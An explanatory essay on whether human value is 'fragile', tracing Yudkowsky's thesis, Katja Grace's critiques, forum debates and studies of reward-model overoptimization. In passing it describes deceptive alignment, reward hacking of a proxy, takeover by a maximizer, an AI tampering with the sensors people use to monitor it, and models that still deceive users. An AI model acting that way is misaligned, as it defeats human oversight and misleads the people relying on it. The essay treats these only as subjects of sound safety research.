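# Katja Grace's "But exactly how complex and fragile?" and the debate over whether human value is fragile

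## Yudkowsky's fragility thesis and Grace's doubts about it

The fragility of value is the claim that optimizing for values slightly different from human ones leads to a future with almost nothing humans value. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence and co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), made the claim in 2009. It became one of the standard reasons for thinking that AI alignment, the work of getting AI systems to pursue what people want, would be very hard. Ten years later Katja Grace, a researcher and writer who runs AI Impacts, said in a short post that she was not convinced. The notes to her Hear This Idea podcast interview, *Katja Grace on Slowing Down AI*, describe AI Impacts as a project on decision-relevant questions about the future of AI. Her post drew a long discussion, partly because the participants held different versions of the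 claim.

### The 2009 essay

Yudkowsky's central claim in *Value is Fragile* (2009) is that the future will hold "almost nothing of worth" unless a goal system shapes it that has taken over people's morals and metamorals reliably and in detail. A goal system here is anything, whether a person or a machine, that steers events toward some outcomes and away from others. Metamorals are, roughly, the standards people use to judge and revise their morals, as when someone decides that an old rule is unfair and should be dropped.

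The metamorals matter because Yudkowsky did not want to preserve the ethics of his own day unchanged. He said he would be happy with a galaxy full of strange beings whose pleasures he could not share, and he thought a future that went well would look like that. He denied only that such a future would come about by itself, without anything descended from human standards to guide it.

Yudkowsky's examples each take a mind with nearly all of human value and remove one piece. A mind without boredom, the dislike of doing the same thing over and over, would find the single best experience and replay it until the end of time. A mind that kept the feelings people enjoy, but not the idea that those feelings should be about something real, would feel that it had made a great discovery or helped a friend without ever doing either. In the reverse case, an agent makes genuine discoveries but places no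 value on conscious experience, and the universe ends up with nobody in it to enjoy them. Yudkowsky admitted that he did not quite know whether such an agent is possible, since consciousness still confused him.

Yudkowsky concluded that "a single blow and all value shatters", but added that only some single omissions would do this, though more than one would. He did not say how many such omissions there are, or what share of the possible mistakes they make up.

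Yudkowsky's essay mostly states its conclusion. By his own account, the defense of the claim runs through three quarters of his posts on the blog Overcoming Bias. The essay does sketch a reply to one natural objection, that boredom evolved because it is useful and so any successful mind should have it. Yudkowsky answered that an efficient agent explores only as much as is useful and then exploits the best thing it has found. He considered the human appetite for novelty for its own sake a quirk of how evolution built people. He also argued that a lost value stays lost, because valuable things come about when something that values them acts to produce them, and once no such agent remains, nothing will work to restore them.

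A little decision theory helps explain the mechanism in these examples. A utility function assigns every possible outcome a number, with higher numbers for better outcomes; someone might score holidays by hours of sunshine. A maximizer is an agent that picks whichever available option scores highest on its utility function. Yudkowsky's standard example is the paperclip maximizer, which takes whatever action leads to the most paperclips. A proxy is an approximate measure of value that a system pursues in place of the true one. For example, a school that wants its pupils to learn may pursue exam results. Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, is the tendency of a proxy to stop tracking its target once someone optimizes it hard. In the school's case, teachers drill pupils on past exam papers, and results go up but the pupils learn less.

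Suppose an agent has a hundred hours to fill and a hundred experiences to choose from, each an hour long. Each is worth between 5 and 10 points to a human the first time, with the best worth 10, and nothing on a repeat. Having each experience once is therefore worth more than 500 points. Suppose also that the agent maximizes a proxy that values every experience correctly but counts repeats at full value. The proxy is exactly right about any schedule without repeats, but the agent spends all hundred hours on the best experience, because the proxy gives that schedule 1,000 points. The schedule is worth only 10 points to a human, less than two percent of what was available. An agent that also ignored repeats but picked each hour's experience at random would have about 63 different experiences and lose only a bit over a third of the value, so the missing rule does the most damage when the agent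 maximizes.

### Complexity is a separate claim

People often mention fragility in the same breath as complexity of value, the claim that what humans care about has no short description. MIRI's *Five theses, two lemmas, and a couple of strategic implications* (2013) keeps the two apart. MIRI puts complexity in terms of Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given object:

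K(x) = min { length(p) : U(p) = x }

Here p ranges over programs and U is a fixed general-purpose computer. A million alternating zeros and ones have a very low K, because a one-line loop prints them. A million coin tosses almost certainly have a K of about a million bits, because no program that prints them is much shorter than the list itself. MIRI's thesis is that it takes a long program to specify human preferences, even in the idealized form they would take after people had thought everything through.

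Yudkowsky's wiki entry *Complexity of value*, last updated in 2016, adds the condition that the AI has to be complete when its programmers finish it, without looking at humans any further. Such an AI needs a large amount of data in its utility function from the start. The definition doesn't rule out a machine that gets the data by learning from people, and a long description is much less of an obstacle if nobody has to write it.

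Fragility concerns how much is lost through a mistake. In MIRI's illustration, a caller who gets nine of the ten digits of Eliezer Yudkowsky's phone number right does not reach someone 90 percent similar to him. The example also shows that fragility is independent of complexity. A ten-digit number is simple, at about 33 bits, and one wrong digit still loses everything, whereas a photograph of a meadow takes millions of bits, and thousands of them can change before anyone notices. Human value might be like the photograph, complex but fairly tolerant of errors, so evidence that it is complex does not settle whether it is fragile.

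Statements of the fragility thesis differ on how much value a mistake would destroy. Yudkowsky wrote in 2009 that the future would contain "almost nothing of worth". An older wiki page, LessWrong's *Complexity of value*, has a milder version, in which losing a small part of the rules could lead to results most people would now find unacceptable. Such a future could still contain a good deal of value. MIRI starts with the weak claim that getting a goal system 90 percent right does not yield 90 percent of the value, which would be true if it yielded 60 percent. It then adds the strong claim that there are several dimensions whose removal would eliminate almost all of the value. A critic of fragility has to say which of these claims they dispute, and Grace disputed the strong one.

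### Grace's post, in order

Katja Grace's *But exactly how complex and fragile?* (2019) opens with a disclaimer that the post is about her own confusions. She writes that others have probably discussed the matter at length somewhere, and that she would welcome being pointed there or corrected.

She then restates what she calls the traditional argument that alignment is hard. Nobody can easily spell out what a good future would contain, and most futures that fit a description that is "even a little bit wrong" will have no value. In all the illustrations she has seen, someone defines value by listing its conditions, the way a philosopher analyzes a concept, but forgets boredom or consciousness, and the universe ends up repetitive or unconscious. Grace was not yet persuaded that the problem is "world-destroyingly hard".

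Her first reason is that people could do better than the unlucky author in these stories. One way is machine learning, in which a system learns a pattern from examples rather than from written rules. She expects that a system that learned what human flourishing looks like across many scenarios would come much closer to human values than a handwritten definition. Another way is for a hundred people to spend a hundred years writing a very detailed description. That is ten thousand person-years of work, compared with the hour or so that a writer spends imagining how somebody more ignorant might slip up. Grace can imagine the result being pretty close, though she says she has no good sense of how far off it would be. She grants that neither method would arrive at exactly human values.

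Second, although some error remains, she doubts that "basically any distance" between the description and what is truly good means losing everything. She thinks this claim rests on a few examples in which the written values leave something out entirely, and on the assumption of a fast takeoff, in which AI capability rises abruptly and one system then runs the world with whatever values it has at the time.

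Grace is right about the 2009 essay, since each of its cases removes a value entirely. MIRI's 2013 list includes a case in which a value is weakened but still present. An alien species shares almost all of human value but has its "parameter" for boredom set much lower, and it might spend most of its computing power replaying one peak experience. But "much lower" is hardly a small error, and MIRI does not work out how low the setting would have to be before the future lost its value. Grace guesses that a learning system makes milder errors, like those in a machine-generated face that looks slightly off, whereas a written description of a face might leave out the nostrils.

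Grace thinks the speed of takeover is "perhaps a bigger thing." She agrees that imperfect alignment is a big problem if an AI seizes the world suddenly, though even then it is not obvious to her that all value would be lost. If AI instead becomes a large part of the world's systems while people can still modify it and build replacements, much depends on whether they can correct it faster than its influence grows. She calls these empirical questions about the scales of different effects, rather than questions about whether the description of value is analytically perfect. She had not seen much analysis of the scales, but her quick judgment was that they did not obviously look bad.

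For support, she points out that the world is already full of agents and processes that broad human values do not govern, such as corporations, competitions and political dynamics, and also full of forces that correct them, such as law and social pressure. She finds this "pretty alarming" already, but she does not think it obvious that imperfectly aligned AI would be worse, and it might even help. Her largest remaining worry is that AI gains power fast, correction is slow, and somewhat misaligned values become permanent. She thinks even that future might strike us as a wondrous utopia, though it would fall short of the best one we could have designed with thousands of years of careful thought. She would change her mind if given an argument that one effect is totally overwhelming.

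Nearly every step in this argument is a guess, and Grace labels it as one. The post has no model and no data. Its force comes from the questions Grace puts to the other side about how large the error is, how much value is lost with it, and how quickly anyone can respond. In one place she makes her task a little too easy. Yudkowsky claimed that some omissions are fatal, not that any distance from human values is, so showing that many small errors are harmless would not refute him. On his version the kind of error matters as well as its size, and the builders of a system would want some reason to believe that its errors were not in the fatal dimensions.

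### From the thesis to a conclusion about AI

Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher who later reviewed the post, thought the post and its comments had missed the thesis entirely. He objected that Grace's paraphrase leaves out a step, because a slightly wrong description of the future does harm only when someone gives it to a utility maximizer and runs it. Yudkowsky's sentence isn't about that step. It is about any future that lacks a steering force with inherited human values, whether that force is humanity itself, an aligned AI, augmented humans using AI tools, or even benevolent aliens. Turner treats fragility as a measure of sensitivity, so in his view the sentence can be true or false regardless of how hard alignment is.

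Turner also noticed a gap in the thesis, since a future that nobody optimizes for human values won't necessarily contain almost nothing of worth. To fill the gap, he suggested that even a merely decent world by human standards uses matter and energy, and that most other goals are better served by using those resources for something else.

Turner is plainly right about the wording of the sentence. But Grace's paraphrase is partly defensible, because she presented it as the traditional argument that alignment is hard, without attributing it to Yudkowsky, and his essay is easy to read that way, since it discusses superintelligences and a universe tiled with paperclips. Turner also credited her with recognizing that fragility alone does not show that alignment is hard.

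MIRI's list includes several of them. The intelligence explosion thesis is that a sufficiently smart AI can quickly make itself far smarter, for instance by improving its own algorithms, which would put it in a position to decide the future. The orthogonality thesis is that almost any level of intelligence can go together with almost any final goal, so a machine does not acquire human values merely by being clever. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) defends this thesis, with some caveats, in *The Superintelligent Will*. The thesis of convergent instrumental goals is that most final goals give an agent reason to gather matter and energy, including what people depend on.

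Even with all three in place, the argument depends on three further conditions. First, the AI must push hard on its goals, as the maximizer with a hundred hours does and the random chooser does not. Second, the goals must be wrong in one of the dimensions that matter. MIRI allowed for an exception here: if an AI worked out what is right by modeling how people make decisions and what they would want if they knew more, small differences in its builders' good intentions might not matter much. Grace's proposal to learn values from examples is similar, but it leaves out the step of working out what people would want if they knew more. Third, the error must last, so nobody can notice and repair it while repair is still possible.

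In her 2019 post, Grace disputes that errors in an AI's learned values would be fatal and that people would have no time to fix them. She does not challenge orthogonality or convergent instrumental goals.

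## Whether learned values leave out anything essential

In Grace's comparison with faces, a written description may leave out the nostrils, much as the value systems in Yudkowsky's examples leave out boredom or consciousness. A system trained on photographs can learn to include nostrils without anyone listing them, because nearly every photograph shows them. A face without nostrils would fit the data badly, so training would push the system away from producing one. The mistakes that remain are mostly those that have little effect on how well a face fits the data, such as mismatched earrings.

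Grace (2022) put this more sharply in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, writing that Yudkowsky's examples show that value is "not resilient to having components of it moved to zero". She considers this a weird usage of "fragile" and argues that it implies little about smaller errors, which are the kind she expects from a system trained on a lot of data. Human faces are fragile by the same standard, because a face with no nose stops looking like a face. Yet she found almost no blatant errors on a website of machine-generated portraits, though she reports once seeing a person whose face was neon green goo. She guesses that writing values down seemed closer to the plan in 2009, and that people remembered the conclusion that value is fragile but never updated it for deep learning.

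The agent with a hundred hours to fill, for example, lost over 98 percent of the value because its proxy counted repeats in full, which amounts to leaving boredom out. Suppose a learned proxy includes boredom but makes it too weak, counting a repeat for a tenth of a first time when a human would count it for nothing. The best repeat then scores 1 point and every new experience scores at least 5, so the agent still chooses a hundred different experiences and loses no value. This example favors Grace's argument, however, because the proxy has the right form and only one number is wrong. Her critics doubt that learning can be relied on to produce errors of that kind.

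### The gap d

Grace uses d for the distance between human goals and the goals an AI ends up with in a particular training run. She argues that human values cover a region rather than a single point, so d can be above zero without disaster if it is small enough. Training uses a finite number of examples, so the learned function never fits the true one exactly, which raises d. Training might also produce a system that only pretends to have the intended goals (deceptive alignment), in which case d could be almost anything. If builders avoid deceptive alignment, she finds it plausible that d is very small.

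Grace gives several reasons to think that the values an AI learns may be close enough to human values to avoid catastrophe. People seem to learn their own values partly from examples, so the differences between people arise in a similar way to an AI's errors and may be similar in size. An AI's builders can also reduce those errors with more data. The things she has seen AI learn so far look close to the originals. She also cannot think of a slight difference in values that would be catastrophic, and she asks whether it would be a moral disaster if an AI valued satisfaction slightly too much relative to joy, even across the whole cosmos.

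The comparison with human learning is weaker than it looks, because children who learn from different examples still have the same kind of brain, and a neural network does not start out with one. Grace also mentions a possible catastrophic difference that should perhaps have worried her more. An AI might look at everything people fail to do, conclude that they like things as they are, and crush any effort to improve things. More data of the same kind would not correct this error, since more inaction would seem to confirm it. A commenter on her 2019 post had raised the more general objection that a system needs assumptions about which behavior is a mistake in order to infer values from behavior. Whoever writes those assumptions down can leave something out, just as someone writing a list of values can.

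In her Hear This Idea interview, which came after the 2022 essay, Grace said that the step from goal-directed AI to bad goals was perhaps where she felt "most hopeful". When the interviewer brought up stories in which a genie grants a wish too literally, Grace replied that learning from examples is more like having the genie watch you take many good trips to the café and then do the same. She also said that this part of the argument particularly confused her, and that she might have misunderstood other people's views. Despite her doubts about fragility, she was still worried about AI. When she last worked through the numbers, she put the chance of the world being destroyed at about 19 percent, and she thought she might now go higher.

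Grace's tone was darker in April 2026, when she wrote in *AI* (Grace, 2026) that nobody knows what values the coming AI agents have, or how far those values differ from human ones. She also made the stronger claim that these agents do not have values conducive to a long future of human flourishing, which is hard to reconcile with a very small d. But she doesn't mention fragility there, and she notes that she covered the same thoughts in a 2023 talk, so the post is weak evidence that she has changed her mind about fragility.

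### What counts as close

Grace treats d as a distance without saying how to measure it. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, had raised this problem in the top-rated comment on her 2019 post. He thought "lose everything if there is any distance at all" oversimplified the fragility argument. Two outcomes that are close together in human concepts may be far apart in a neural network's internal representation, and vice versa. Counting changed pixels, for example, is a bad way to measure the distance between portraits, because shifting a photograph slightly to the left changes many pixels without anyone noticing, while painting out the pupils changes very few and ruins the face. Wentworth argued that nobody knows the right measure for values, and that value is certainly fragile under many of the mathematically simple ones.

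Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, answered that machine learning seems very good at learning distance measures. Simple handwritten rules for vision or speech would also be fragile, but learned systems handle both tasks well. He anticipated the objection that tiny, carefully chosen changes to a picture can fool an image classifier. He attributed this to training on still images, which are too limited to teach human concepts. A system that also had touch and sound, and could act on the world and observe the results, would learn to see things more as people do. He did not claim to know what the equivalent data for values would be.

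Wentworth replied that a network can become excellent at predicting hidden pixels without judging similarity as humans do. Only the similarity judgments matter for safety, because two estimates of human value that the AI treats as similar may be disastrously different for people. Shah predicted that vision models trained on richer data would have roughly the human concept of a tree. Wentworth came to agree about trees, but he did not expect the same of values, which people cannot define.

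By then Shah and Wentworth were arguing about what the prediction was for. Shah said he was forecasting what would happen, as he thought Grace was, and did not claim that anyone could verify it. Wentworth called a system that nobody could verify "completely useless for AI safety". Someone objected that the point of safety research is to save the world, whether or not anybody verified anything beforehand. The reply was that an engineer building the world's largest bridge would not go ahead merely because smaller bridges had a good record. She would want simulations of the new bridge, since it might fail in ways the smaller ones never revealed.

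The bridge analogy is a good argument about when to build, but it is a weaker reply to Grace, who asked how likely a bad outcome is. A good record with smaller bridges is some evidence about that. Shah made a similar objection, saying he would like to hear Wentworth's reasons if Wentworth believed unverified systems were nearly certain to end in disaster. Wentworth explained that he had read Grace as asking why safety researchers care about fragility, so the two had partly been answering different questions.

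Wentworth later suggested asking under which distance measures human values are fragile, instead of simply whether they are fragile. The scenario would then determine the measure. If one AI took over quickly, the measure would depend on which outcomes that AI treats as similar. In a world run by competing AI companies, two outcomes might count as close because they were equally profitable, even if they affected people very differently. This improves on leaving the distance d unspecified, but it gives no number for any scenario.

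It is also easier to check what a system has learned about faces than about values, because anyone can see at a glance when a generated face is wrong. Nobody has seen a good distant future, and people who try to describe one disagree. A commenter in 2019 was more worried about this "ignorance of values" than about complexity or fragility. If people do not know what they really want in unfamiliar situations, designers cannot specify it and an AI cannot learn it from them. The AI could try to learn how people would like to deliberate about their values, but the commenter thought that working out which kinds of deliberation are good was itself a very hard philosophical and social project.

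Another commenter asked what an AI trained on human examples would conclude about person-affecting views, on which an outcome is bad only if it is bad for some particular person, or about whether one person's torture is worse than specks of dust in the eyes of a vast number of people. People answer such questions differently, so the examples don't settle them. This is a serious problem for Grace's d, because d is the distance from a target that nobody can locate. But humans steering the future by themselves would be just as ignorant of the answers.

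### GPT-4 as a judge of outcomes

By 2023, OpenAI's language model GPT-4 could discuss ethical problems sensibly and generally did what its users meant. Matthew Barnett argued that MIRI's researchers should therefore consider alignment easier than they had before. His argument was about value specification, the problem of producing a function that ranks outcomes as humans would, which he distinguished from merely understanding human values. A model might understand those values and still be useless as a judge, because it could lie or say nothing. GPT-4 gives its judgments when asked, and Barnett thought they came close to an average person's. He expected that people would soon be able to ask a later model whether an outcome was good and use its answers as an adequate value function.

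Barnett's evidence included a 2017 talk by Nate Soares of MIRI. Soares described the scene in *Fantasia* where Mickey Mouse orders a magic broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room, and called it "pretty realistic" as fictional depictions of AI go. Barnett did not expect AI systems of the near future to fail dramatically at that task or anything like it. He thought the complexity of value shows that an AI has to learn human values instead of having them written in by hand, but is little evidence about whether alignment is hard. He was willing to consider bets on this, but he gave no measured rate of agreement between GPT-4 and people, so "about as good as an average person" is his impression from using it.

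Yudkowsky replied that he had never, since 1996, thought it would be hard to get a superintelligence to predict what a human would approve of. He thought the hard part was making it want those things. People who share his view often say "the genie knows, but doesn't care". *Alignment Implications of LLM Successes* (2023), an imaginary debate between a pessimist and an optimist, illustrates the point with a captured alien who is forced to act in a play. She can learn to play an obedient character perfectly, but the director cannot tell from her performance whether she plans to rebel after the show. The optimist answers that the alien had goals of her own before she learned her lines, whereas a language model is made by fitting a function to human text, so there may be no separate agent behind the character it plays.

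Barnett answered that Yudkowsky had misread him. His post claimed that MIRI used to present two hard problems, writing down the right function and getting an AI to pursue it, and that the first now looked much easier. It did not argue that GPT-4 cares about human value, and it explicitly rejected the idea that anyone at MIRI had thought it would be hard to get a superintelligence to understand humans. One participant summed up Barnett's case by saying that a program could now contain the short instruction to call GPT and ask it what is good. An opponent replied that "dial a random phone number and ask" is just as short, and nobody thinks it solves alignment. Others pointed out that a stranger on the phone is slow and lacks context, while a language model could be part of the system and follow its reasoning. The phone comparison shows that a good judge is no help if a more powerful system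 has no reason to obey it. But that is the second problem, and anyone who makes the comparison more or less grants Barnett's point about the first.

Soares made a different reply, which does bear on specification. He wrote that the hard part had always been "singling out concepts that are robustly worth optimizing for", rather than knowing what to do when a woman in labor needs to get to the hospital and the car has a flat tire. In his view, answering ethical dilemmas as well as a human does not single out those concepts. Another commenter thought that Barnett used "human values" to mean what people say when asked, while MIRI meant something closer to what Yudkowsky calls coherent extrapolated volition, roughly what humanity would want if it knew more and had thought for longer. On this reading, GPT-4 could supply the first, but working out the second might take as much original thought as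 new science does.

Barnett thought this set the bar too high. He asked who could single out what is worth optimizing for if ordinary people cannot. He also noted that Yudkowsky had recommended starting with AI limited to particular tasks, which needs a much less complete account of value, and had still called that approach "insanely difficult". Barnett thought GPT-4 was substantial progress on that smaller problem. He challenged Soares to name a kind of moral reflection that humans can do but models would not be able to do by, say, 2028. Soares proposed training a model only on text from before 1990 and asking it what superintelligent machines should do. He did not expect upcoming models to come up with anything like coherent extrapolated volition, though he said this would test the ability he had in mind only tangentially.

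In the same exchange, Soares conceded that he thinks sufficiently careful humans can specify good values indirectly, by directing an AI toward whatever people would endorse after proper reflection. If this works, learning values is not "all that hard", and most of the alignment problem lies in making an AI pursue any chosen goal at all. He had often brought up the fragility of value because it was the first step that most audiences needed. He also warned that a language model's picture of a careful human may have subtle flaws in how it reflects, and that over a long process of reflection these could grow into large differences in the result. On his view, then, small errors can still be fatal, but they are errors in a method of reasoning about value rather than the omission of a particular value such as boredom.

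### What Yudkowsky argued in 2008

*Magical Categories* (Yudkowsky, 2008) is unusually direct evidence about whether MIRI ever thought specification was hard. It attacked Bill Hibbard's 2001 proposal to train simple machines to recognize happiness in human faces, voices and body language, and then build the result into more intelligent machines as their values. Yudkowsky predicted that such a machine would fill the galaxy with tiny molecular smiley faces. Hibbard replied that a superintelligence would be better than people at recognizing expressions and would certainly not make that mistake.

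Yudkowsky's counterargument starts with counting. A black-and-white image 256 pixels on a side has 65,536 pixels, so the number of possible images, and of ways to sort them into smiles and everything else, is

images: N = 2^65,536  
concepts: 2^N

Each labeled image rules out half of the remaining concepts. A learner with no preference among concepts would therefore need every possible image to identify the right one. Any real learner has such preferences, known as its inductive bias, and they determine how it classifies new cases. Photographs of smiles, frowns, cats and boats fit the concepts "smile" and "smile or molecular smiley face" equally well.

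He added a story, which he said might not be true, about an army project to detect camouflaged tanks. Researchers took 200 photographs and trained a neural network on half of them, and it classified the other half perfectly. The Pentagon then found that it did no better than chance. The network had learned to recognize the weather instead of tanks, because the photographs with tanks had been taken on cloudy days and the others on sunny days.

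Yudkowsky concluded that "the real problem of Friendly AI is one of communication", Friendly AI being his name for AI that is safe and good for people. He meant communicating the boundaries of a category like "good", which no training data from the AI's "childhood" could fully define. He wrote that a novice thinks the problem is to coerce an AI that has desires of its own. This supports Barnett, because it shows that in 2008 Yudkowsky regarded conveying the concept as a central difficulty, which the later slogan about the genie leaves out. His 2008 view doesn't contradict what he said in 2023, since a superintelligence might predict human approval perfectly after it was too late to shape its goals. One person on Yudkowsky's side of the 2023 debate admitted that neither of them had predicted language ability as good as GPT-4's so early.

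An aside in the essay has aged badly. Yudkowsky mocked the idea of making a chess player by running a neural network over winning and losing sequences of moves. A later commenter pointed out that DeepMind's AlphaZero basically learns this way, from games against itself. A defender of the passage objected that AlphaGo, an earlier Go program, had also relied heavily on searching through possible moves. But in DeepMind's tests, one of AlphaGo's networks played without search and won 85 percent of its games against Pachi, the strongest open-source Go program, which ran 100,000 simulations per move.

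Other parts of the essay are harder to dismiss. Yudkowsky wrote that pictures of living and dead people from ancient Greece could not teach an AI whether switching off life support is murder, because nobody in ancient Greece was on life support. New technology creates cases that people themselves must argue about, and a powerful AI would create many of them. GPT-4's good answers to familiar dilemmas do not show how it would handle new ones.

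The optimist in *Alignment Implications of LLM Successes* challenges the counting argument with an experiment. A small neural network was trained on 80 percent of the possible problems in addition modulo 59, which works like adding hours on a 59-hour clock. It learned a correct method and got the remaining problems right. There are 59 × 59 = 3,481 problems, so about 696 were left out of training. Roughly 59^696 different rules, a number with more than 1,200 digits, agree with the training problems, yet training found one that also works on the rest.

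So a huge number of possible wrong concepts does not by itself make a system likely to learn one. The experiment is less reassuring about smiley faces, because the problems held back for testing came from the same pool as the training problems. The tank network also passed a test on held-back examples from its training pool, and failed only when the Pentagon supplied its own photographs.

People still disagree about much newer models. In *Dialogue* (2026), an unedited online conversation, a researcher known as Davidad holds that between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5, a later model from Anthropic, language models went from merely mirroring human values to grasping what it means to be good. His partner in the conversation thinks that neither humans nor models have discovered a general concept of goodness. He says that human morals fail badly outside familiar situations and that models give contradictory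 answers to different wordings of the same question.

Davidad's evidence is mostly his own long experience talking to models, and he acknowledges that some people will find this suspicious. He also agrees that models in 2026 still often try to deceive their users. When asked whether question-and-answer benchmarks can capture the quality he means, he replied "Not at all." If models usually agreed with ordinary people on ordinary dilemmas, that would support what Barnett said about GPT-4, but it would not settle this newer dispute, which is about cases where ordinary people have no reliable answer to compare with the model's.

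## What strong optimization does to a small error

The portraits that impressed Grace came from a system trained to produce typical faces. A maximizer would instead use its knowledge of faces to search for the image that scored highest as a face. A commenter on her 2019 post suggested trying this with cats and a classifier, a network that labels pictures. If the image that the classifier rates as most catlike still looks like a cat to people, then the best possible world by a learned standard of value might be pretty good too. The commenter then found a discouraging passage, which said that when researchers optimize a picture purely to make a network's neurons fire, they get noise and meaningless fine patterns.

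### The most facelike face

Nate Soares made the same objection to Grace's 2022 essay. He accepted that an AI can work out what a face is, but asked people to wake him "when the allegedly maximally-facelike image looks human".

One reader answered with an experiment on StyleGAN2-ADA, a face generator in the same family as the one that made Grace's portraits. It turns a list of random numbers into a picture. The numbers follow bell curves centered on zero, so the most probable list is all zeros. The reader fed in that list and got an ordinary face.

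But the most probable face need not be the one that scores highest as a face. Another participant pointed out that a language model's most probable essay is a single word, which is no use to someone who wants a really good essay. Generators like StyleGAN are trained alongside a second network, the discriminator, which estimates whether a picture is a real photograph. Soares's test would be closer to a search for the picture that the discriminator scores highest. In *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*, the alignment researchers Jenner and Treutlein (2022) state flatly that this picture is not a face.

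A defender of Grace replied that nobody has to use a judge that way. Diffusion models, which turn noise into a picture in many small steps, combine a model of what real images look like with a nudge toward the requested subject. He thought AI systems might plan similarly, by combining a model of realistic futures with a judge of good ones. He conceded that giving the judge more influence makes the plans score higher but also makes them less realistic.

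His opponent answered that the nudge works only because the result stays close to typical images. He predicted that a diffusion model trained on every kind of image except faces would be very bad at making faces. A very good future poses the same problem, since nothing in the training data looks like it. Jenner and Treutlein raise a similar problem, that a system cannot reach superhuman performance by imitation when there are no examples of it. Grace's analogy is therefore most convincing for AI that does roughly what people already do. An AI that has to do much better must rely more on its judge.

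Alex Turner thought Soares's test was confused for another reason. He denied that agents choose plans by maximizing the activation of their own concepts. Turner has a concept of a wonderful relationship, but he is not searching for the partner who would activate that concept as strongly as physically possible, and he would not want to find such a partner. Another participant guessed that a picture designed to activate the human brain's face detectors as strongly as possible would look monstrous too. People get by with imperfect detectors because they don't search for the inputs that fool them.

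Turner's reply works if the AI's values also influence which plans it thinks of, but not if one part of the system produces a great many plans and another part picks the one with the highest score. Engineers do build systems of the second kind.

Ege Erdil and Ronny Fernandez discussed the generated faces from Grace's essay in a recorded conversation. Erdil guessed that one or two in a million would look very unrealistic. That error rate hardly matters for portraits, but he would not let an arbitrarily powerful optimizer act on the generator's understanding of faces, because good average performance does not limit how much damage a rare mistake can do. Fernandez, who had liked Grace's argument, thought that people judge plans and worlds less reliably than faces, so a system could learn to produce things that only look good. He concluded that the main difficulty was getting an AI to reveal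 what it knows about a plan, rather than the complexity of human values.

### Fragility as sensitivity

In his review of Grace's 2019 post, Turner makes the dispute more precise by asking how much the value of the final outcome, by human standards, changes when the goals of whoever is in control change slightly. The answer depends on what he calls the dynamics, which are everything else that affects how goals turn into outcomes, such as how hard the agent optimizes and how the society around it responds. Two people can therefore agree on the size of an error but disagree about fragility if one imagines a single maximizer taking over quickly and the other imagines many weaker systems keeping each other in check.

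John Wentworth put part of this into mathematical form. Let u(w) be the true value of a possible world w, and u'(w) the value the proxy gives it. He asks when the reachable world that maximizes u' is also nearly the best reachable world by u. In his toy model, u is a hill with the best world at the summit. An error that moves the agent's target along a flat ridge lowers u only a little, while an equally large error toward a cliff lowers it a great deal. Wentworth said the model had a very long list of problems, and Turner was unsure whether there were good theorems to find.

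There is at least one simple result, which Turner mentions in his review. Suppose u and u' differ by at most e in every possible world. Let b be the truly best world and c the one that the maximizer chooses. Then:

u(c) ≥ u'(c) − e  
u'(c) ≥ u'(b)  
u'(b) ≥ u(b) − e

The first and third lines hold because the proxy is never off by more than e, and the second holds because c has the highest proxy score. Together they give u(c) ≥ u(b) − 2e, so the maximizer loses at most 2e, however hard it searches. So not every error loses everything, if we measure an error by its largest value across all possible worlds.

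The actual loss can be much smaller than 2e. In the earlier example with a hundred hours to fill, the proxy with weak boredom overrated a hundred rounds of the best experience by 99 points, so the bound allows a loss of up to 198 points, but the agent lost nothing.

Training does not provide this kind of guarantee, because it makes the error small on average over the training examples, and a small average can hide an enormous error somewhere. Suppose there are a million possible worlds, with true values spread evenly from 0 to 1. The proxy is exactly right about all of them except one, to which it gives a score of 10 although the true value is −100. The average error is 110 divided by a million, or 0.00011. Now compare a maximizer with quantilizers, agents that pick at random from some top-scoring fraction of their options:

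| The agent picks at random from | Average proxy score | Average true value |
|---|---|---|
| All worlds | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| The top 10 percent by proxy score | 0.950 | 0.949 |
| The top 1 percent | 0.996 | 0.985 |
| The top 0.1 percent | 1.009 | 0.899 |
| The top 0.01 percent | 1.090 | −0.010 |
| The single top world | 10 | −100 |

The proxy score keeps rising as the agent becomes more selective, but the true value peaks and then collapses. An agent that picks from the top fraction q can multiply the average error by at most 1/q. It reaches that limit when all the error lies within that fraction. An average error of 0.00011 can grow to a harmless 0.011 when the agent picks from the top 1 percent, and to 110 when it picks the single top world.

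The example has a catastrophic world only because it was built to have one, and Grace could fairly ask why we should expect anything similar from a learned proxy. Jenner and Treutlein accept the 2e bound and agree that human values are not fragile to errors that are small everywhere, but they expect a proxy to be nearly right about situations people understand and completely wrong about others. For example, an AI might tamper with all the sensors people use to monitor it, so that everything looks fine. People who rate outcomes by what they see would give this one the highest rating, and a proxy trained on their ratings would learn to do the same. More ratings of the same kind would not help. This gives a reason to expect the worst error exactly where the proxy score is highest, which makes the constructed example more realistic than it looks.

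### Measurements of overoptimization

Companies that train language models face a small version of this problem. They often train a reward model, a network that predicts which of two answers a person would prefer, and then adjust the language model to score well on it. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton studied what happens when this adjustment goes too far. They used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of the human, trained proxy reward models on its preferences, and optimized against the proxies. This setup let them measure the true score as well as the proxy score.

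The simplest way to optimize is best-of-N, which means generating N answers and keeping the one that the proxy likes most. Researchers measure the amount of optimization by the KL divergence K, which is roughly how far the new distribution of answers has moved from the original one. For best-of-N, the usual formula is

K = log N − (N − 1)/N

Gao and his colleagues found that the gold score at first rose in proportion to the square root of K, then leveled off and fell. For best-of-N they fitted the curve d(α − βd), where d is the square root of K and α and β are constants for a given proxy. The curve peaks at d = α/(2β), and further optimization makes the answers worse. According to the summary in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026), larger proxy reward models reached higher gold scores, while the size of the language model made little difference across the two sizes Gao's team tried.

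Grace expects more data to bring an AI's values closer to human ones. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, measured how much data helps in this setting. Their gold model had 70 billion parameters, and their proxies had 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained the proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, then had each one choose among up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts. The best gain a proxy could achieve grew roughly with the square root of log M, where M is the number of comparisons. That quantity grows by only about 40 percent when M goes from 600 to 300,000.

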